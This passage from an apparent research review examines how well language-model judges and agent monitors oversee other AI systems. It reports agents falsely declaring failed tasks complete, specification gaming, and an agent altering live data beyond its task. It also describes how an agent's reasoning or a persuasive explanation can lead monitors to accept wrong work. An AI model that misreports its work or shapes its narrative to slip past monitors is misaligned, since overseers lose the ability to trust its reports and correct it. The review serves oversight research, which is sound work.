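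Oh and colleagues' results are also evidence against the idea that judges only re-solve the problem. A judge that only compared a response with its own answer should usually reject right answers to questions it had got wrong. PaLM-2 accepted 89% of such answers, and 91% of right answers to questions it had got right. For GPT-4 the two figures were 78% and 79%, though the first is based on only 45 answers. PaLM-2 accepted most answers of any kind, so its result may only reflect leniency. GPT-4 was more selective and may have recognised answers that it couldn't recall unaided.

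To the extent that a model judges an answer by solving the problem again, its errors as a judge come from the same weakness as its errors as a solver, and a better solver should make a better judge. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how well a model solves the task before using it as a judge, and not using it if it does no better than chance. They restrict their argument to questions with a single right answer and no scoring guide. A judge doesn't need to be able to produce an answer itself if it can check the answer easily, for instance by testing whether the units are consistent.

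### Whether checking improves faster than answering

Some evidence suggests that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, wanted to use models to screen proposed answers to unsolved questions. They tested the models on 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Each model answered the questions and then judged the other models' answers without seeing the key. From weaker to stronger models, judging accuracy rose faster than answering accuracy. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but gave the right verdict on 65% of the answers it judged.

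These two percentages are hard to compare because a model can easily guess a yes-or-no verdict correctly but will almost never guess the answer to such a question. Nie and colleagues' figures imply that only about 65 of the 500 answers in a related test were right. A judge that rejected every answer would therefore have been 87% accurate, well above o3's result with any simple prompt that asked for one verdict.

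Their figures for the simplest prompt also let readers separate discriminability from leniency (c, where a lower value means the judge accepts more).

| Judge | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6% | 91% | 89% | 0.11 | −1.27 |
| o3-mini | 24.0% | 97% | 87% | 0.75 | −1.50 |
| o3 | 58.1% | 78% | 45% | 0.92 | −0.33 |

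From o3-mini to o3, accuracy more than doubled, but d′, a measure of discrimination, rose only from 0.75 to 0.92. Most of the improvement came from o3 accepting far fewer answers. With a more detailed prompt, o3's d′ was about 0.6, compared with 1.25 for o3-mini, although o3-mini's value depends on a single right answer that it rejected. These results are weak evidence that stronger models become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and fairly good evidence that they become less credulous.

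Stricter judging can still be useful. Nie and colleagues' best screening procedure accepted an answer only if it passed several rounds of checks by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the accepted answers, 40% were right, compared with 13% before screening, but the procedure rejected three quarters of the right answers. The researchers also found that o3 judged answers more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the simplest prompt, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly.

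### Judging research proposals

An overseer may also have to judge work that has no single right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

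The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred choice 60% of the time. The others scored as low as 41%, and none could be clearly distinguished from guessing. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best of 19 guessers could come close to Fable 5's result. But Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, so its result is less likely to be pure luck.

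Newer models were not reliably better at this kind of judgment, so general progress in AI evidently does not improve it automatically. Claude Opus 5, one of the most recent models tested, scored within the range expected from guessing, as did Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

The human standard in *TASTE* is uncertain. Researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, so *TASTE* measures agreement on a selected set of clearer cases. One reader objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web.

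*TASTE* does not measure how well each model writes proposals, so it cannot show whether models are worse at judging proposals than at writing them. It does identify two faults in the judging. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, contrary to the scoring guide. Removing that question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

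## Wrong answers that come with an explanation

Judges often read an answer along with its reasoning, and plausible but wrong reasoning may have misled some judges in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Cai and colleagues tested whether such reasoning misleads judges by showing them the same answers with and without an explanation.

The 14 judges were multimodal models. Each saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no answer key. It rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the researchers counted the lower two ratings as rejections. The 180 questions were about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly.

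Some answers were shown without an explanation. Others came with either a plain justification, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote afterward in 80 to 100 words, or the chain of thought it had produced along with the answer. For the persuasion condition, GPT-5.4 mini rewrote that chain of thought using each of 41 techniques, such as compliments, expert endorsement and threats.

There were also two controls, empty text and mismatched text. The empty text had the form of an explanation but no content specific to the question. One example, for a chart of national incomes, was the claim that the "spatial arrangement and relative proportions" of the highlighted regions offered important clues. The mismatched text was the reasoning for a different question of the same type.

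| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched text | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

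Explanations that supported the answer made the judges more lenient. They rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often, and right answers about 11 points less often. The criterion c therefore dropped by about 0.4, while discriminability, d′, showed no clear change. The confidence intervals for d′ include rises of up to 0.3 and falls of up to 0.16.

Explanations raised the judges' acceptance of wrong answers about as much as their acceptance of right ones, so the judges became more lenient without becoming noticeably better at telling the two apart. Some extra leniency would have been reasonable if the explanations had helped them do that. They could have used the help, since they answered only 52% of the questions correctly themselves.

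Overall accuracy does not reflect most of the damage. With plain justifications, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers, but also about 9 more of the 84 right ones, so its accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to about 56.5%. The effect is much clearer when the verdicts are used to estimate GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy. The model got 47% of these questions right, but someone relying on the judges' acceptance rates would estimate 67% without explanations and 78% with plain justifications.

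Even after calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a judge accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when it came with a supportive explanation. With empty text instead, the judge accepted the answer 10% of the time, which roughly indicates how often a verdict changes just because the prompt does.

Adding an explanation affected the eight open models most, lowering the share of wrong answers they rejected by about 20 percentage points on average. InternVL3.5-8B rejected 41.7% of wrong answers without an explanation and 10.4% with a plain justification. Four of the six proprietary models dropped by between 4 and 13 points. The other two rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 61.5% to between 64% and 68%, and GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28% to between 34% and 39%.

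It is unclear what protected these two models. Cai and colleagues set each judge's built-in reasoning to the lowest level available: "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have reasoned more than the rest, but that can't explain Luna's result. Luna also wasn't protected on a second set of questions, about identifying objects in everyday scenes, where its rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with plain justifications.

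### Questions the judges could answer themselves

Relying on an explanation is more reasonable when a judge doesn't know the answer, so Cai and colleagues tested judges on questions they could usually answer. They chose 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly, and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers with persuasive explanations. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers shown alone and 77% of those shown with an explanation. The rejection rate was lower with an explanation for 11 of the 14 judges, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro, Luna and GPT-5.4.

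This result is the closest the experiment comes to showing a role effect. A judge that silently solved each question and rejected any answer that differed from its own would have rejected at least 93% of these wrong answers. The judges' actual rejection rate was 9 points lower when they saw no explanation, and it dropped another 7 points when they saw one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet it accepted 14% of the wrong answers without explanations and 20% with persuasive ones.

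The 9-point shortfall is a difference between judging and answering, much like the solve-to-judge gap. The further 7 points are a difference between two conditions within judging, so they can't show an effect of the role itself. Showing one would require a comparison with models that read the same explanations while answering the questions, for instance as hints from a user. Shapira and colleagues found that models in conversation also gave way to claims that seemed well supported, so at least part of this weakness is probably not specific to judging. The easy set also contains no right answers, so it can't show whether the judges became more lenient or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

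Even if a model's weakness is just as strong when it answers users' questions, it matters more when the model judges other models' answers. Those answers regularly come with reasoning attached, while chatbot users usually don't supply a polished argument for a wrong answer.

### Confidence or apparent support

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that judges accept explained answers because the text seems to give reasons, rather than because it sounds confident. They had three language models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained, from 1 to 5. Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between this rating and how much a technique lowered rejection of wrong answers was 0.00. The most rhetorical technique, threats, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and the least rhetorical, which packed in as much information as possible, lowered it by 14.4. Plain justifications contained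 less rhetoric than any of the techniques and lowered rejection just as much on average.

Empty text made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers, so they weren't accepting answers simply because an explanation was present. Mismatched text had a much larger effect. When the reasoning belonged to another question, the judges rejected more than half of the right answers, even though they were instructed to judge only the final answer. They evidently detected that the explanations were irrelevant and counted this against the answers.

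But the judges did not respond in proportion to the strength of the support. The researchers used another language model to estimate how strongly each text implied the proposed answer. Plain justifications scored 0.70 and chains of thought 0.49, but the chains of thought had a slightly larger effect on the judges. On the questions about everyday scenes, plain justifications cut the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer cut it further, to 50.3%, even though the box shows only where the object is and not whether it answers the question.

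These results don't rule out an effect of confidence, because no condition paired a bold assertion with a lack of reasons. None of the techniques produced very heavy rhetoric (their average ratings ran from about 1.8 to 3.0 on the five-point scale), and every rewrite kept the original evidence. The empty text claimed only "moderate confidence" in its conclusion.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that a change of tone shifted verdicts in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a study of how model judges rationalise their choices. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so a tie was usually the right verdict. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

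The study used three judging prompts. With the direct prompt, the judge had to pick the better summary and explain why. With the criteria prompt, it had to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing. With the evidence-first prompt, it had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the document or the summaries, and then score the summaries from those notes alone before stating a preference.

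Tapwal and colleagues then rewrote one summary in each pair to sound more assertive, without changing its facts. Among other things, they measured the shift in that summary's share of the verdicts. For example, a rise from 10% to 18% would be a shift of 0.08. Depending on the judge, the shift was 0.04 to 0.11 with the direct prompt, 0.08 to 0.14 with the criteria prompt and 0.00 to 0.02 with the evidence-first prompt.

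Tapwal and colleagues mainly measure the share of all movement in verdicts that went to the assertive summary rather than to ties or the other summary. This was 0.35 to 0.65 with the direct prompt, 0.90 to 0.96 with the criteria prompt and at most 0.15 with the evidence-first prompt. Asking the judges to assess each criterion thus made them more susceptible to tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive style earns undeserved credit on criteria such as fluency.

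The evidence-first prompt seemed to work as a defence, but on a test that was easy for it. Before any rewriting, judges using this prompt called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie. That is mostly correct for near-identical summaries, but the same judges may not notice a real difference in quality. Strict instructions made one of Usami and colleagues' judges miss many real differences. The evidence-first study also gives no confidence intervals and tests only small models.

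The two experiments are compatible if tone matters mainly when judges have little other information. Tapwal and colleagues' summaries differed almost only in tone. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the judge had an image that contradicted the wrong answer and a text that gave reasons for that answer, and adding rhetoric to those reasons made no difference. The language models that refereed conference papers for Wang, Liu and colleagues also gave no extra credit for bolder claims. Reasons that appear to support a wrong answer therefore seem a more serious problem for judges than a confident tone, though nobody has yet varied the two independently in a large experiment with strong judges.

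### Long reasoning and stronger judges

Current models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer has to decide whether to show it to the judge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, compared the two options with ten judges and 500 questions from each of several datasets. They call GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 strong judges because of their size and accuracy on factual questions, and the other seven weak. The judges had to respond, without reasoning first, with "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so "uncertain" covers both doubt and rejection.

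Tu and colleagues report wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. The table below converts their figures for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, into shares of the wrong and the right answers, and adds d′. Each cell gives the value without the reasoning, then with it.

| Reasoning written by | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
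| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.88 → 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% | 1.39 → 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% | 2.50 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 2.59 → 0.42 |

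When Qwen3-8B wrote the reasoning, weak judges accepted more answers and strong judges mostly accepted fewer. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence. In one of their examples, the judges spotted an error in the reasoning and then rejected a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy also rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

But 77% of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, so a judge could improve its accuracy just by rejecting more, which seems to be what happened. The d′ of all three strong judges fell slightly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from accepting 91% of the right answers to 56%. With only 116 right answers, a small change in d′ means little, but these results show no sign that reading the reasoning made strong judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

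The reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, misled every judge tested. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. The drop in d′ is far too large to be an artefact, and it goes beyond what Cai and colleagues found. Their judges already discriminated poorly, with an average d′ of about 0.6, so it had little room to fall. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged DeepSeek's bare answers well but lost most of that ability when they saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning looks highly plausible even when it is wrong, though they didn't test this.

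A strong judge can be suspicious of a weak model's reasoning and still accept a strong model's, so the judge's strength matters less than it first appears. This is worrying for oversight, where the system under review may be at least as capable as the overseer.

On easy mathematics problems, the same leniency raised GPT-4o's score as a judge because most of the answers were correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 95.6% of a set of school-level word problems, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 95.6%. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the answer key on 66.4% of the answers without DeepSeek's reasoning and 95.0% with it. But GPT-4o also accepted more of the 22 wrong answers when it saw the reasoning, 16 compared with 5.

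To find out which features of the reasoning matter, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. When these came at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. In that test 44.8% of the answers were right, so GPT-4o must have rejected most of the right ones. Putting the same statements at the end lowered its rate only to 39.2%. False statements usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more of them didn't consistently increase the effect. The statements had no bearing on whether the answers were correct, so the judges were again grading answers partly on the coherence of the surrounding text.

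Language models can overlook serious gaps in a coherent text. In *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini rated the completeness of mathematical solutions from 0 to 4. The researchers had deleted some of the middle steps from 450 solutions in which people had checked every step. With 70% of those middle steps gone, the average score was still about 3. The judges did better when they had to check whether one particular step followed from those before it. They caught 83% to 95% of the illogical steps that the researchers had planted, but also objected to 10% to 30% of sound ones. When they had to find the planted step in a whole solution, they picked the right one only 56% to 68% of the time. Judges may therefore find many errors when they examine individual steps, yet give too much credit when they rate the whole text.

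### Changing the judge's instructions

One possible remedy is to tell the judge to be careful. Cai and colleagues gave ten of their judges persuasive explanations to read and tried five one-sentence additions to the prompt.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, ordinary prompt | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Told to accept answers conservatively | 30.4% | 14.3% |
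| Told to determine its own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| Warned that the explanation may bias it | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| Warned that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Told to summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Warnings had almost no effect on average. The conservative instruction and having the judges answer first worked best. Cai and colleagues describe the gains as 25% and 13%, but these are relative increases, equal to 6 and 3 percentage points. The judges had lost 16 points by reading the explanations.

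Most of the benefit of the conservative instruction came from two models, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, which each rejected about 22 percentage points more of the wrong answers. The other eight gained 2 points on average. The instruction also seems to have changed only the threshold for rejecting an answer. Gemma 3-12B went from rejecting 26% of wrong answers to 49%, but its rejections of right answers also rose, from 10% to 25%. Its sensitivity (d′) stayed at 0.64, while its threshold (c) rose from −0.97 to −0.36. A stricter threshold is useful if the judge was too lenient, but it doesn't help the judge recognise a bad explanation.

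Having the judge answer the question first ought to work better, because it gives the judge something to compare the proposed answer with. It did help Gemini 3 Flash, which rejected 37% of wrong answers instead of 31%, while rejecting hardly any more right ones. But this was a weak test, because the judges could output only a letter and had their built-in reasoning at its lowest setting, so they had little chance to work out an answer before giving a verdict. Sun and colleagues got much better results by training a judge to write out its own solution first.

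Explanations can still sway a judge that reasons aloud. In another test, six open models rated answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Plain justifications raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points when they thought step by step first, compared with 14.1 when they gave the rating directly. But reasoning also raised their ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation, so wrong answers with a justification were rated higher after reasoning (73) than under the direct prompt (70).

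Developers could also withhold the explanation. Without explanations, the ten judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers on average, and no instruction brought them back to that rate once they saw explanations. Withholding DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning would also have prevented most of the errors it caused GPT-4o to make on factual questions. But judges reject more right answers when they don't see an explanation, especially if they can't easily check the result themselves. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-4o rejected 34% of DeepSeek-V3.1's right answers without the reasoning and 2% with it.

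## Monitors that rely on an agent's own account of its work

A monitor of agents usually reads far more text from the system it reviews than a judge of single answers. An agent that operates a computer may take dozens of steps, and at each one it can write down what it sees, what it plans to do and what it thinks it has achieved. This commentary is useful evidence, but the agent may be wrong about its own work, and the monitor then has to notice that the commentary doesn't match what happened.

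*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *false success* for a run in which the agent declares a task complete but has failed it. In one example, the task required the agent to run "git status", a command that lists the uncommitted changes in a software project. Neither the command nor its output appeared in the terminal, but the agent's narration presented the task as done. In another, an agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file. The formula returned zero, although the source data were visibly not zero.

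### How often monitors accept failed runs

The *OSReward* test set has 1,019 runs by agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models, working on websites, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people read every run independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents succeeded in 440 runs and failed in 579. Sun, Cheng and colleagues then asked 27 models whether each run had succeeded. They call these models judges, but the models act as monitors. Each model saw the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, plus the last five screenshots.

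The most accurate monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the right verdict on 89.7% of the runs, and GPT-5.5 did so on 89.5%. On a hard subset of 284 runs, Opus 4.8 again scored highest, at 69.7%, while the average monitor scored 52%. A monitor that rejected every run would have scored the same as Opus 4.8, because about 70% of the hard runs were failures. The researchers drew this subset mostly from runs on which the human readers had disagreed and deliberately included more failures, so a steep drop is unsurprising.

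The table gives their results for four of the monitors, with the discriminability (d′) and criterion (c) that follow from them.

| Monitor | Runs | Failed runs rejected | Successful runs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All | 88.9% | 8.9% | 2.57 | −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hard | 69.7% | 30.2% | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All | 80.3% | 2.5% | 2.81 | −0.55 |
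| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hard | 45.5% | 9.3% | 1.21 | −0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | All | 92.2% | 27.0% | 2.03 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | Hard | 77.3% | 69.8% | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | All | 69.0% | 3.2% | 2.35 | −0.68 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 17.2% | 9.3% | 0.38 | −1.13 |

Sonnet 4.6 missed more than half of the hard failures, but it told failures from successes about as well as Opus 4.8 did. It accepted runs more readily, so a stricter threshold could remove much of its disadvantage. A stricter threshold wouldn't help GPT-4o on the hard runs, because it could barely tell failures from successes there.

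The 27 monitors together made three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, and the strongest monitors made about two. Two thirds of all errors were acceptances of incomplete tasks. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the monitors' leniency, because the set has more failed runs than successful ones. A monitor with the same error rate on both would make 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. Opus 4.8 was barely lenient, accepting 11% of the failed runs and rejecting 9% of the successful ones.

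Most of the monitors erred towards accepting incomplete tasks, but a few erred towards rejecting complete ones. Sun, Cheng and colleagues write that accepting an incomplete task was every monitor's most common error, but this can't be right for GPT-5.2, whose rates imply about 45 wrong acceptances and 119 wrong rejections.

Training can reduce a monitor's bias toward accepting runs without making it better at telling failures from successes. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained the small Qwen3.5-9B on about 97,000 judgments on which strong monitors had agreed, and then on runs that it still tended to misjudge, mostly false successes. Afterward it rejected 58% of hard failures, up from 14%, but also 34% of hard successes, up from 2%. Its bias toward accepting shrank (c went from −1.54 to −0.11), while its measured ability to tell the two apart fell (d′ went from 0.92 to 0.61). The first d′ is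 imprecise because it depends on two rejected runs, but nothing suggests an improvement. The trained model is still more useful than one that accepts nearly everything, especially where a wrong acceptance would reward an agent for failing.

### What the verdicts depend on

Sun, Cheng and colleagues blame the leniency on the agent's narrative, which they say influences monitors more than the screenshots do. They tested this by changing one part of the input at a time.

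| Change to the input | Loss of accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning and actions removed | 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Reasoning removed, actions kept | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Fewer or different screenshots | Under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Same input, with random sampling | Little | 6–9% |

Changing the screenshots thus affected verdicts no more than rerunning the same monitor did. Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. Removing the text had a much larger effect, especially on web tasks, where the words an agent types often reveal what it was trying to do.

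But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers removed all of the text but never all of the screenshots. The text also includes the list of actions, which is a log of what the agent tried to do, not a claim about the result. The agent's reasoning is closer to a narrative, and removing it changed only slightly more verdicts than random sampling did.

Removing the agent's reasoning also made monitors slightly less accurate, so on these runs the reasoning helped them more than it misled them. The reasoning could still have made monitors more lenient, but we can't tell without knowing whether the changed verdicts were mainly acceptances or rejections. Removing the reasoning also leaves some claims of completion in the record, because an agent may end its run with an action that means "done".

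The monitors made these errors even though they had been warned in their prompt that the agent's history "may incorrectly claim success or failure" and that the actions listed in it might not have worked. Cai and colleagues' warnings about persuasive explanations of single answers had almost no effect either. More reasoning by the monitor added only 2.8 points to the accuracy of the weakest model tested and 0.4 to that of the strongest.

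*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides more direct evidence that an agent's reasoning can cause wrong acceptances. It reports that changing only the reasoning of web agents, with their actions and observations held fixed, raised their monitors' rate of wrong acceptances by up to 90%. However, reasoning that someone has altered on purpose may be more misleading than what agents ordinarily write.

Two workshop papers found that monitors can do better when they have less information about an agent. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five models and found that an agent's reasoning could mislead them on tasks involving reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the intended work. GPT-5, however, did well just by reading the record directly. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that current monitors often performed better when they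 saw less of the agent's reasoning and actions.

These findings seem to conflict with the small loss of accuracy in *OSReward*. One possible explanation is that the *OSReward* agents were mostly trying to do the task, so their reasoning helped a monitor follow what they did. When an agent is cheating or sabotaging its task, its reasoning may instead make its conduct look legitimate. If so, whether a developer should show the monitor an agent's reasoning depends on the kind of failure the monitor is meant to catch.

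### Wrong acceptances without the agent's words

Monitors also accept failed runs when they see none of the agent's prose. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave monitors the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 runs on websites and desktop computers, but left out text written by the agents. Depending on the model, the monitors rejected 34% to 78% of the failed runs and accepted 80% to 96% of the successful ones. The researchers call the tendency to accept failed runs *agreement bias*.

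In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product and put the first result in the shopping cart without sorting by price. It never checked out, but the monitor accepted the run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found similar errors in phone tasks. Some monitors accepted a screen that only resembled the right one, overlooked an unfinished part of the task, or missed a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest". A monitor can make any of these mistakes even when it reads no false claims.

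Andrade and colleagues reduced the problem with a fairly simple change to the procedure. They first showed the monitor only the task and the opening screen, and asked it to describe what a good run would involve. The monitor then used that description to judge the run. With this change, GPT-4.1 mini rejected 65% of failed runs, up from 40%, while its rejections of successful runs rose only from 4% to 8%. GPT-5 rejected 87% of failed runs, up from 78%, and 15% of successful runs, up from 14%.

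Both models became stricter and also somewhat better at telling failures from successes, with d′ rising by about 0.3. This suggests that monitors can often identify what a task requires but don't fully use that knowledge when reading an agent's record. Sun, Yu and colleagues got a similar benefit from training a judge to solve a problem before reading the answers.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested the effect of an agent's words by removing them. The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In a typical false success, the agent told a customer that it had processed a refund, but the database had no record of one. About 36% of the 1,730 failed runs were false successes. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, then had to tell false successes from real ones.

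The five models did little better than guessing. Their average AUC (the chance of ranking a random pair of runs correctly) was 0.53 with the full record, 0.56 without the agent's closing message and 0.54 without any of the agent's prose. With about 100 runs of each kind, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Giving the models the full task specification didn't help either. A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled runs reached an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks in the same domains, so the records did contain usable clues.

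Advani concludes that the monitors anchor on the agent's confident closing language. The main evidence is that the monitors rated runs in which the agent claimed success as more complete than runs in which it admitted failure. But an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, so a careful reader would also rate those runs lower. The difference also persisted when Advani removed all of the agent's prose, so something else in the records must have contributed to it.

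Another of Advani's tests used agents that left only a log of their calls to other software, and every run failed. The monitors' AUC was at most 0.54, which Advani treats as further evidence that monitors fail. But a monitor that rejected every run with equal confidence would have been right every time and still scored 0.5, so the result is weak evidence of how well monitors detect false successes.

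### Monitors that look for misbehaviour

In these experiments, a monitor judges whether a task is complete. Many monitors instead have to judge whether the agent did something it shouldn't have. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable response to the same kind of request, such as a secure and an insecure version of a program. The paper reports the *miss rate*, the share of misbehaviour that a monitor fails to flag, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of acceptable responses that it flags.

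The cases cover three kinds of misbehaviour. Safety violations include harmful answers and insecure code. In the sycophancy cases, a model had solved a problem correctly but switched to a wrong answer when the prompt suggested one. Specification gaming means meeting the stated measure of success while defeating its purpose, such as by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. The ranges below are for GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B with the simplest prompt.

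| Misbehaviour | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1–49% | 29–52% |
| Sycophancy and bias | 24–49% | 14–25% |
| Specification gaming | 10–38% | 47–65% |

These four monitors showed no general lean towards acceptance. All four had more false alarms than misses on specification gaming, and three did on safety violations, but all four had more misses than false alarms on sycophancy. A sycophantic answer may look like an ordinary solution, so a monitor may have to work out the right answer to see that anything is wrong.

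Among the 22 models, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Much of the difference between monitors is therefore in their threshold for flagging misbehaviour. Some prompts also act largely by changing this threshold. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it found, its miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. Some of the false alarms may be justified, because answers to harmful questions counted as acceptable if human raters had preferred them to an alternative, and the better of two answers can still be harmful.

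The monitors' instructions probably explain part of the contrast with *OSReward*. Yang, Hu and colleagues told their monitors to act as rigorous safety auditors, which invites suspicion, while Sun, Cheng and colleagues asked whether the agent had "reasonably completed" the task. The cases also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. But it does show that models acting as overseers don't always err towards acceptance.

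In July 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that develops monitors, published *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*. The paper reports severity scores from 16 models acting as monitors on 2,904 coding sessions. The researchers had another model insert a failure into each session, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, and the monitors rated its severity from 1 to 10. The reference scores came from a more elaborate process in which several models knew what the inserted failure was. The researchers checked 100 of these scores by hand and agreed with 99.

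Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score sessions higher than the reference, while the Claude models tended to score them lower. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored the same sessions higher than most of the other models did, but their averages were still at or below the reference. Overall, the models seem somewhat lenient, though the reference scores may be a little high, since models that know about an inserted failure may take it more seriously.

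In one session, the user asked the agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent also ran a full process that altered live data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the violation but gave it 2, partly because the fix was correct and the process finished without errors. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave it 5, and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. Sonnet 4.6 excused a violation it had noticed, which is a different weakness from believing a false claim.

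In another session, a monitor would have been right to rely on the agent's account. The agent saved an access token in a file and correctly explained that tokens of this type are public by design. The reference score was 2. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of this reasoning and gave 3, but GPT-5.5 gave 7 and the small GPT-5.4 Nano gave 8. A monitor that discounts everything an agent says about its own work will therefore raise false alarms.

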